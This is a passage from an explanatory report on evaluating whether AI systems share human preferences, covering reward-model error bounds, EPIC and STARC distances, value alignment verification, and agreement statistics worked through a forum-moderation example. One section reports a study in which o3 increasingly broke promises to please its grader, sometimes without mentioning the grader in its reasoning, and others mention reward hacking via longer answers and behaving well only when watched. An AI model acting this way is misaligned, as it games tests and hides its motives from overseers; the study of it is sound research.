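
When the ideal policy always gives the same response, C is one divided by the base model's chance of giving that response. If the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, so a high C means poor coverage.

Their theorem holds for any prompt, any base model and any way of using the reward model to choose a response. For every C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward function, a reward model with error $\varepsilon^2$, and a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C, such that the regret compared with that policy is

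$$\text{regret} \geq \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error is 0.01, so $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001. If C is 10,000, the regret can be at least ¼ × √1, or 0.25, which is 25 times the typical error. The regret can be this large because an error of a full point on a one-in-10,000 response adds only 0.0001 to the model's average squared error. If C is 16, the formula gives only 0.01.

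This worst-case result proves that such reward functions exist, not that typical reward models behave this way, and it concerns errors in scores, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. But good average accuracy on ordinary responses can't rule out the worst case when the best responses are rare. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious selection method whose results don't deteriorate as N grows, but the bound still applies to it.

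### Comparing reward functions directly

Some researchers compare the reward functions themselves instead of using test items. A reward function gives a number to each step an AI can take from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a new state $s'$. Measuring how far apart two functions' numbers are doesn't work. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*, multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but doesn't change what the AI would choose. And if all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are close together.

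Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores two kinds of difference between reward functions: changes of scale and *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is any score for states and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a designer might give a robot a small bonus for moving towards a door and take it back when the robot moves away. Over a long run these extras add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$, so they can't change which policy is best.

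To compute EPIC, a researcher first finds $m(s)$, the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random new state, and $\bar{m}$, the average of $m$ over all states. The adjusted reward, which no longer depends on shaping, is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar{m}\right)$$

Subtracting $m(s)$ and adding the discounted $m(s')$ cancels $\Phi$, and subtracting the discounted $\bar{m}$ removes any constant that is left over. The researcher then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a broad sample of steps, and the distance is

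$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Reward functions that differ only in scale or shaping have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an AI follows the best policy for one reward function, its regret by the other is at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the overall size of the rewards. K depends on the sample. Every step that either best policy takes has to appear in the sample at least 1/K as often as the policy takes it.

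In the example of the rare bad response, the true ratings and the reward model's scores correlate at 0.96, so D is only 0.13. But the bad kind of response makes up 1/200 of the sample and all of the trained system's output, so K is 200. The bound on regret is then in the thousands, although the regret can't exceed 10. A small EPIC distance therefore guarantees little if the optimized AI does things that are rare in the sample, and an agreement rate is unreliable in the same situation.

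### From EPIC to STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC treats some equivalent reward functions as different. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. A reward of 10 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 5 for each, so an AI that maximizes its expected reward will act the same way under either. Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), ignores this difference as well as those EPIC ignores.

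A STARC distance takes three steps. One way to do the first is to replace each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\right]$$

where $S'$ is the state that the action leads to, and $V$ is the total future reward to expect from a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then act at random than to act at random from the start. The second step divides each adjusted function by its overall size, and the third measures the distance $d$ between the two.

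The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between $L \times d$ and $U \times d$, where $d$ is the distance and $L$ and $U$ are constants. EPIC gives neither bound on regret measured this way. But $U$ depends on the environment, so a small distance doesn't show that regret is low until someone works out how large $U$ is.

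In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimating the distance was harder in a more realistic setting, a simulated robot arm. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 for two opposite ones. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only push the estimate up, and note that the order of the distances was still right.

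The main obstacle for AI evaluation is that both measures need the true reward function, and nobody has written down human preferences in that form. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true function is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and they suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human judgments. A reward model's distance from the true function is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true function. But that second distance is unknown, and estimating it requires the same missing information about human preferences.

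Their other suggestion is to compare many reward models and trust large clusters of similar ones more, since several methods reached the same result independently. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found that capable language models increasingly do. A chatbot is harder to compare because it has no written reward function of its own, so researchers have to infer one from its choices.

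### A short test for shared values

*Value alignment verification* gives a pass or a fail instead of a distance. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Value Alignment Verification* and compared it to a driving test that any robot can take, with a few well-chosen questions. They count a robot as aligned in an environment if every policy that is best by its reward function is also best by the human's.

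Suppose a delivery robot cares only about delays and trampled flower beds. Its owner thinks trampling a bed is as bad as a 20-minute delay. In this neighbourhood, going around a bed takes 5, 12 or 30 minutes, so the owner wants the robot to go around when that takes 5 or 12 minutes and to cut across when it takes 30. Any robot that treats a trampled bed as equal to a delay of between 12 and 30 minutes will always do as the owner wants. Two questions, about the 12-minute and 30-minute detours, are enough to check this.

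A test that includes the 12-minute detour doesn't need the five-minute one, because a robot that accepts a 12-minute detour will also accept a shorter one. A robot that ruins a bed whenever going around it would take 12 minutes could still get a 99 percent agreement rate on a test of 1,000 detours if 990 of them were five minutes long.

Brown and colleagues generalize this reasoning to any number of features. They assume that the human and the robot value each situation by a weighted sum of the same features. Each choice the human would make rules out some sets of weights. Many of these choices are redundant, and the few that remain form the test. The test works if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, the values it gives to states and actions, or its preferences between sequences of events.

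The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the robot is rational, meaning it always does what is best by its own reward function. The second is that this function depends on the same features as the human's. If the delivery robot's reward also depends on whether a camera is recording it, right answers on camera don't prove what it will do when it isn't being recorded.

Watching a robot's actions is also a weaker test than asking for its preferences, and Brown and colleagues show that actions alone can't establish exact alignment in general. For instance, a robot that is indifferent to everything could behave well during the test and badly afterwards, because it has no reason to prefer either. But they also prove that if the tester can design the environments, seeing a robot's full policy in two of them can be enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of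 others.

Language models fit these assumptions poorly. Their answers can change with the wording or order of the options, and nobody has a complete list of the features they respond to. The exact tests also assume that the human knows their own reward function. Brown and colleagues offer an approximate method for people who can only say which of two outcomes they prefer, and they tried it in a driving simulation.

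### Do more accurate reward models train better models?

Developers can check how much these problems matter in practice by training language models with different reward models and comparing the results. The usual way to do this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots.

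Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* partly to better predict reward models' later performance. It mostly tests whether a model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results, which is high enough to make the benchmark useful for predicting this kind of performance.

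But choosing among 16 responses is fairly weak optimization. The reward model with the rare flaw would return the bad kind of response only about 8 percent of the time. Training can push a model much further, and the benchmark was less helpful in that setting. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models. Poor reward models tended to give poor results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots. Some of the highest scorers barely helped, because they came from a different line of models than the chatbot or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

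A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a chatbot poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how little the model's scores vary. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish −1 and every sensible response a score between 0.50 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but a chatbot that never writes gibberish gets almost the same score for its better and worse responses, so it learns slowly.

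Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores over the chatbot's own responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. For a simplified kind of language model, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every comparison wrong. Their experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters support the general point. The same reward model can give one chatbot's responses a wide range of scores and another's a narrow one, which may partly explain why the line of models mattered in Malik and colleagues' work.

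A disappointing chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the reward model had the wrong preferences, since it may have had the right ones but trained the chatbot too slowly. Other failures are more like the example of the rare response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a small reward model whose scores rose during training mainly because the chatbot wrote longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a reward model about ten times the size. RewardBench scores were a useful guide overall, but a reward model's vulnerability to tricks like longer answers mattered more.

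Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes. It was right on 79 percent of new pairs. Smaller judges then learned to imitate it. At every size, those that reasoned before giving a verdict matched the reference judge more often than those that gave one straight away.

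Each small judge then trained a writing model, and the reference judge rated the stories those models wrote. In seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered straight away trained the writing model with the higher peak rating, although only five of those differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. In a separate test, an earlier version of one judge, which matched the reference judge 79.2 percent of the time, trained a better writing model than a later version that matched it 82.3 percent of the time.

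The reference judge stands in for the true preferences here, so the study can show that agreement on a fixed set of stories poorly predicts results by that judge's standard, but it can't show which writing models people would like best. The reference judge answers without reasoning, and it may share quirks with the other judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI compare 80 pairs of stories, the supposedly better writing models won only 42. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from such a model began with the same line. The reference judge rated these stories highly, but readers probably wouldn't want them all to start alike.

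### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A language model can resemble the delivery robot that behaves well only on camera. During reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores the model's work. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes and a model that follows whatever the grader rewards will give the same answers. Both will have a perfect agreement rate, however many items the test contains. To tell them apart, a researcher has to create cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

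Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

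The researchers used two saved versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They then gave both versions a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
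|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have broken the promise more often in the second column of results, where the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions broke it less often there, and the difference was much larger for the late version. On an ordinary honesty test, the late version would have looked very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader.

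The pattern appeared in coding tasks as well as promises. Højmark and colleagues also taught models that the grader and another party preferred different but equally good coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. Its choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

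Both copies need to learn about a conflict because the model may otherwise assume that one party's preference is shared by another. If it learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks, for example, it may use them because it thinks users like them too. This happened in early trials. To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. A version trained to cheat on tests was also much more responsive to the grader than the original model, shifting by an average of 86 percentage points instead of 33.

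Telling a model in its instructions what the grader wants would have been easier but less reliable, because the model may agree with users only to pass what it sees as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either. On tasks designed to reveal whether a model acts on the grader's preferences, the two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs but acted on its preferences in 39 to 42 percent, so in some runs they did so without mentioning the grader.

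These results come from coding tasks and unreleased versions of o3, and a model may follow the grader less in ordinary conversation. The invented documents may also have had side effects. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set than it had before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. That can't easily explain why the gap between the two copies was almost five times as large late in training. But the gap doesn't show why a model follows the grader, because a model that treats approval as its goal would get the same result as one that seeks approval only to avoid being retrained.

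## How should an evaluation measure shared preferences?

A test of fixed questions can show where an AI's decisions differ from people's and how much the differences matter, but only if someone plans for this before collecting answers. It can't show why the AI gives the answers it does. Suppose an online forum is choosing between two AIs, D and E, to decide which reported posts to remove. Its members report about 100,000 posts a month.

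### Decide what to claim, and about which items

The claim "D shares our members' preferences" is too vague to test, so the forum could instead test whether D sides with the majority of members about as often as a single member does, both overall and on posts that could lead to someone getting hurt. The forum should write down this narrower claim and the measures it will use before seeing any results, because different measures can rank AIs differently.

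The claim also determines the population of items, here a typical month's reported posts. A general-purpose chatbot has no such obvious population, so anyone testing its moral views has to choose one.

### Oversample the items that matter, then reweight

The forum first sorts all 100,000 posts by stakes, using a written list that includes threats, home addresses and messages from people in crisis. It also sorts them by how much people are likely to agree, which it has to guess because nobody has answered yet. To do this, it could have several language models, other than D and E, judge every post, and treat the posts they disagree on as contested. Ryu and colleagues' small check on grammar corrections suggests that when models disagree on an item, people tend to disagree on it too.

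A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain only about 20 high-stakes ones, so the forum uses *stratified sampling*, drawing a separate sample from each group, or stratum.

| Stratum | Posts per month | Expected in a random 1,000 | Forum's sample | Posts that each sampled post represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, consensus | 86,000 | 860 | 400 | 215 |
| Routine, contested | 12,000 | 120 | 300 | 40 |
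| High-stakes, consensus | 1,500 | 15 | 200 | 7.5 |
| High-stakes, contested | 500 | 5 | 100 | 5 |

To estimate a rate for the whole month, the forum gives each stratum its real share of the posts. If stratum $s$ contains $N_s$ of the $N$ posts, and the AI matches people on $m_s$ of the $n_s$ posts sampled from it, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{N}\cdot\frac{m_s}{n_s}$$

A wrong guess about whether a post is contested doesn't bias this estimate, because the post's weight depends only on the stratum it came from. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses such weights to make estimates for all 19,405 publications from a human check of 1,000.

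When a sample deliberately overrepresents some kinds of cases, its unweighted agreement rate is a poor guide to agreement outside the sample. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) oversampled rare categories and left out overall accuracy because it would "mostly reflect our sampling choices". *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its human checks evenly across nine models and the AI judge's score levels, and warns that its agreement figures describe that sample, not the benchmark's usual output.

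*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a reason besides stakes to sample unevenly. It recommends collecting more human reviews where an AI predicts people's ratings poorly and fewer where it predicts them well.

### Collect several answers and publish them all

Six members judge each of the 1,000 posts. The majority answer of the first five is the reference, and the human agreement rate is the share of posts on which the sixth member's answer matches it. Counting the sixth member's own vote in the majority would inflate that rate. On a contested post, even a panel of five may not reflect what most members think.

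The forum then publishes the counts.

| Stratum | Majority's answer | Posts | D removes | E removes | Sixth person removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, consensus | Remove | 20 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| | Keep | 380 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| Routine, contested | Remove | 120 | 24 | 90 | 70 |
| | Keep | 180 | 24 | 60 | 76 |
| High-stakes, consensus | Remove | 160 | 120 | 158 | 155 |
| | Keep | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
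| High-stakes, contested | Remove | 50 | 10 | 38 | 29 |
| | Keep | 50 | 10 | 20 | 21 |

Readers who prefer pi or another index to kappa can calculate it from these numbers and the weights. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion also require the individual answers, so the forum should release those, without names.

Results for each item can also show what is wrong with a test. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in a 21-item checklist on how well studies report their methods. They report the agreement rate, kappa and rank correlations with an expert's ratings, and publish the models' outputs. Average agreement was only about 10 percent on one question. Many of the questions with the lowest agreement were ambiguous or conditional, and rewriting them improved both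 raw and chance-corrected agreement. A single average over the checklist would not have shown which questions to rewrite.

### Which AI is better?

On the routine consensus posts, D matches the majority on 16 + 380 of 400, or 99 percent. Its reweighted agreement rate is

$$0.86 \times 0.99 + 0.12 \times 0.60 + 0.015 \times 0.80 + 0.005 \times 0.50 = 0.938$$

The next table gives this rate with the other measures. Ranges in brackets are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals. In the last row, each high-stakes mistake counts as 20 routine ones.

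| Measure | D | E | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate in the sample, unweighted | 78.6% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Agreement rate, reweighted | 93.8% (92.7–94.9) | 92.8% (91.0–94.5) | 92.1% (90.5–93.7) |
| Kappa, reweighted | 0.60 (0.51–0.69) | 0.68 (0.61–0.75) | 0.63 (0.56–0.71) |
| Routine, consensus | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Routine, contested | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| High-stakes, consensus | 80% (74–85) | 98% (95–99) | 97% |
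| High-stakes, contested | 50% | 68% | 58% |
| Stakes-weighted loss per 100 posts | 16.7 (14.5–18.9) | 10.8 (8.8–12.9) | 12.7 (10.7–14.7) |

D has the higher reweighted agreement rate, but E does better on kappa, on three of the four strata and on stakes-weighted loss. D's agreement rate is higher because it does best on the routine consensus posts, which make up 86 percent of the total. D removes only 6.4 percent of all posts, while the majority would remove 10.6 percent. Kappa adjusts for these base rates, and D's kappa is slightly below an ordinary member's.

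The human figures are also easy to misread. On high-stakes consensus posts, D matches the majority only 80 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a person. D therefore doesn't meet the claim the forum set out to test, but E does. A report could still truthfully describe D as better than human, because both AIs match the majority slightly more often overall than one person does.

### How should stakes count?

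E makes more mistakes than D, about 7,230 a month compared with 6,210, and most of them are removals of posts that people would keep. Whether that matters more than D's failure to remove threats depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a routine mistake costs 1 and a high-stakes mistake costs $w$, the monthly losses are

$$L_D = 5{,}660 + 550w \qquad L_E = 7{,}040 + 190w$$

The two are equal when $w$ is about 3.8. The forum's members don't need to agree whether leaving up a serious threat is 20 or 200 times as bad as wrongly deleting a joke, as long as they agree that it is more than four times as bad. Publishing this break-even point is more useful than defending one exact value of $w$.

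Unlike regret, this loss covers only mistakes on ordinary posts, not the results of training another model on D's or E's judgments.

Weighting by stakes can raise measured agreement as well as lower it. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) uses 121,070 short grant descriptions, such as "General support" or "Cancer research", to estimate how much private money US universities receive for research. The descriptions cover $126.4 billion. Three people read a sample of 651 and agreed on whether the purpose was research for 77 percent of the descriptions but 91 percent of the money. One description, "Education", accounts for $13.9 billion, and all three readers labelled it not research. A mistake on it would matter more than thousands of mistakes on small grants, so Koomullil drew the sample in proportion to dollars within each stratum.

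### How uncertain are the results?

D leads by one point on the overall agreement rate, but the margin of error is about two points either way, so the sample doesn't show which AI agrees with people more often. E's lead on kappa could also be due to chance. The sample is enough to establish that E does better on the high-stakes consensus posts and has a lower stakes-weighted loss.

Without oversampling, the forum would have learned much less about those posts. In a random sample with 15 of them, D might match people on 12. The estimate would still be 80 percent, but the interval would run from 55 to 93 percent. Even an AI that made no mistakes on 15 posts could have a true error rate of up to 18 percent. With no mistakes on 200 posts, that upper limit falls to 1.5 percent.

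Reweighting has a cost of its own, because a few labels can end up carrying most of the weight. Statisticians describe this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative. With weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the forum's 1,000 posts, this comes to about 527.

The loss was far greater in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. To choose AI judges to score the trained models' responses, the researchers compared candidates with one person's labels for 425 responses. They deliberately included many difficult cases, such as refusals and responses on which two earlier judges disagreed. Each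 labelled refusal therefore represents about 62 responses in the full collection, and each clearly aligned response about 922.

Reweighting lowered every judge's kappa and changed how some of them ranked. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.740 to 0.585, while GPT-4o fell only slightly, from 0.628 to 0.620. But only about 185 of the labels were available for this comparison, and their effective sample size was about 35. The reweighted intervals were two to three times as wide as the unweighted ones and overlapped for all the candidates.

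Domingues and colleagues therefore chose judges partly on the unweighted figure. Their other reason was that 60 to 65 percent of the weight fell on responses they had selected because earlier judges agreed about them, so agreement there was partly built in. Using the unweighted figure seems a sensible way to find judges that handle hard cases well, but 0.740 is not an estimate of agreement over the whole collection, as the researchers acknowledge. They also took no labels from a residual stratum containing about a quarter of the eligible responses, and weighting can't make up for that. Because only one person labelled the responses, they have no rate of agreement between people to compare with the judges' results.

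Results for small groups are even less certain. In a separate set of labels, with about 22 responses per type of misbehaviour, Llama's kappa for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.63.

### Give a range as well as an estimate

Confidence intervals account only for random variation in sampling from one population of posts. The forum's mix of posts may also change, for example during an election. If contested routine posts become more or less common, both AIs' overall agreement rates can change even if their rates on each type of post stay the same.

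| Contested routine posts, as a share of all posts | D's agreement rate | E's agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| 12% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 88.1% |

E overtakes D when contested routine posts make up about 20 percent of the total. Across this range D's rate varies by almost ten points, more than four times the width of its confidence interval. A report giving only 93.8 percent and its interval would make the result seem much more stable than it is. But E has the lower stakes-weighted loss in all three rows if a high-stakes mistake counts as 20 routine ones, so that conclusion doesn't depend on getting the mix exactly right.

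The choice of people can matter as much as the choice of items. Koomullil calculated the research total separately from each reader's labels. The estimates differed by $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval, although all three readers followed the same written rules. Having one reader label more texts would have narrowed the interval without reducing this difference.

### Could the AI replace one of the people?

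Instead of reporting how well an AI agrees with people, some researchers test whether it could take one person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend that at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then sets one person aside, say Ana, and checks on each item whether Ana or the AI agrees with more of the others. A tie counts as a success for both. The AI beats Ana if

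$$\rho_{\text{AI}} > \rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, where $\rho$ is each one's share of successes. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of using an AI. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison with each person set aside, correcting for the number of tests, and the AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

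Suppose Ana and the AI tie on 75 of 100 items, Ana does better on 15 and the AI does better on 10. Ties count as successes for both, so Ana's success rate is 0.90 and the AI's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI counts as beating Ana, because its shortfall of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance (t = −3.0). With an allowance of 0.1, the difference isn't significant (t = −1.0), so the AI doesn't beat her. An AI can therefore "beat" people who agree with the group more often than it does. Passing the test justifies using the AI as a cheaper substitute for another person from the same pool, on the same kind of item.

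On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 matched people about as often as people matched each other. The version used in this test had only 120 items, with about two people per item, so the failures may partly reflect a lack of data. Passing is also harder when people disagree a lot, even for an AI whose judgments are good.

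Common answers distort this test too. In one dataset of news summaries, experts gave 89 percent of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed the test for factual consistency, although its ratings across the whole dataset correlated only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues point out that an AI that always gave the top score would pass because so many comparisons would be ties. They suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority answer is, so that rare answers count for more. This weighting is the opposite of the forum's, which restores the real mix of posts. Giving rare answers more weight helps detect an AI that ignores the items, but the result no longer describes everyday use.

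Calderon and colleagues also prove that an AI that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score. The test therefore measures agreement with the group's shared view, and an AI that never sides with a minority can pass it. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, they suggest giving more weight to items that a single person flags or to people from groups that the speech targets.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every item, a condition that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. The test repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) must grow by less than a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must reliably stay above 0.56 after the swap.

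With each model's best prompts, AI judges passed in 95 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. In one image dataset that also had known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough.

But Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2, because in their simulations random answers could pass once it fell below 0.1. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs were below 0.2, so the test works least well on the kind of data a researcher might especially want to use to check whether an AI shares people's tastes. Their simulations also show that an AI can pass by following the larger of two groups and ignoring the smaller one. They suggest testing each group separately, or using a stricter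 version that also fails an AI if it makes a panel's answers too uniform.

Neither test accounts for stakes unless the researcher builds them in. On a random sample of the forum's posts, D might well pass, because it matches the majority more often than a member does. On high-stakes consensus posts alone, it falls short by 17 points, but this is still within the allowance of 0.2 for experts, so D could pass even there with enough posts. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different allowance, and for threats of violence the allowance should probably be close to zero.

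### Which measure answers which question?

| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement rate | How often do the AI and people give the same answer on these items? | One answer from each side | Depends on the choice of items and on how common each answer is |
| Reweighted agreement rate | How often would they agree in normal use? | The real size of each stratum | A few labels can carry most of the weight |
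| Kappa or pi | Do they agree more than their base rates alone would produce? | Counts for every pair of answers | Can give almost no credit for shared answers on consensus items |
| Agreement by stratum | Where do they disagree? | Enough items in each stratum | Small strata give wide intervals |
| Human ceiling | Does the AI match people as well as one person does? | Several human answers per item | Easy to beat when people disagree |
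| Distance between distributions | Does the AI reproduce how people divide? | Many answers per item from both | Can be right overall and wrong about everyone |
| Item-by-item baseline | Does the AI know what this person prefers? | This person's answers and other people's | Gives no credit where everyone agrees |
| Ideal point | Where does the AI fall on a human scale of preferences? | Many people's answers to shared items | Items may work differently for AIs |
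| Stakes-weighted loss | How much do the disagreements cost? | Agreed costs for each kind of mistake | Depends on those costs |
| Alternative annotator test | Could the AI replace one of these people? | Three or more people per item | The allowance can hide serious mistakes |
| Regret | How bad would the outcome be if the AI acted on its preferences? | The true preferences, or a stand-in | Nobody has the true preferences in full |

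### Is the extra work worth it?

A raw agreement rate has advantages, since anyone can check it by counting and it means the same thing to an engineer and a journalist. Every correction adds an assumption. Kappa assumes a particular definition of chance agreement, reweighting assumes that the strata have the right sizes, and a stakes-weighted loss depends on someone's opinion of how serious each error is. Having many measures also lets a developer choose the one that makes its model look best. D's developer could truthfully quote the agreement rate while E's quoted kappa.

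Simple measures can also work well. Domingues and colleagues compared their detailed benchmark with the rate of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. Across 104 trained models, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change on the benchmark. A researcher who only wanted to know which models had changed most could have used the eight questions and saved a lot of effort.

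But the simple rate often did not show what had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight types of misbehaviour, most often deception. These differences matter to anyone deciding whether to use a model.

The raw rate also makes assumptions, but evaluators don't have to state them. It treats every mistake as equally serious and every test item as equally important. For the forum, this implies that deleting a harmless joke is as bad as leaving up a threat, which hardly anyone would accept. A stakes-weighted loss makes the weights explicit, so people can dispute them.

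Choosing the measures in advance, as Han and Kim did in their study of AI judges' instructions, makes it harder to pick one afterwards because it makes the AI look good. Publishing the counts lets readers undo any correction they distrust. The forum's table has only eight rows, and the arithmetic takes minutes. Most of the work is collecting 6,000 human answers, which some evaluations don't justify. A developer comparing two spam filters on last week's messages, where mistakes do little harm and the sample matches normal use, could reasonably report the raw rate and the four counts behind it.
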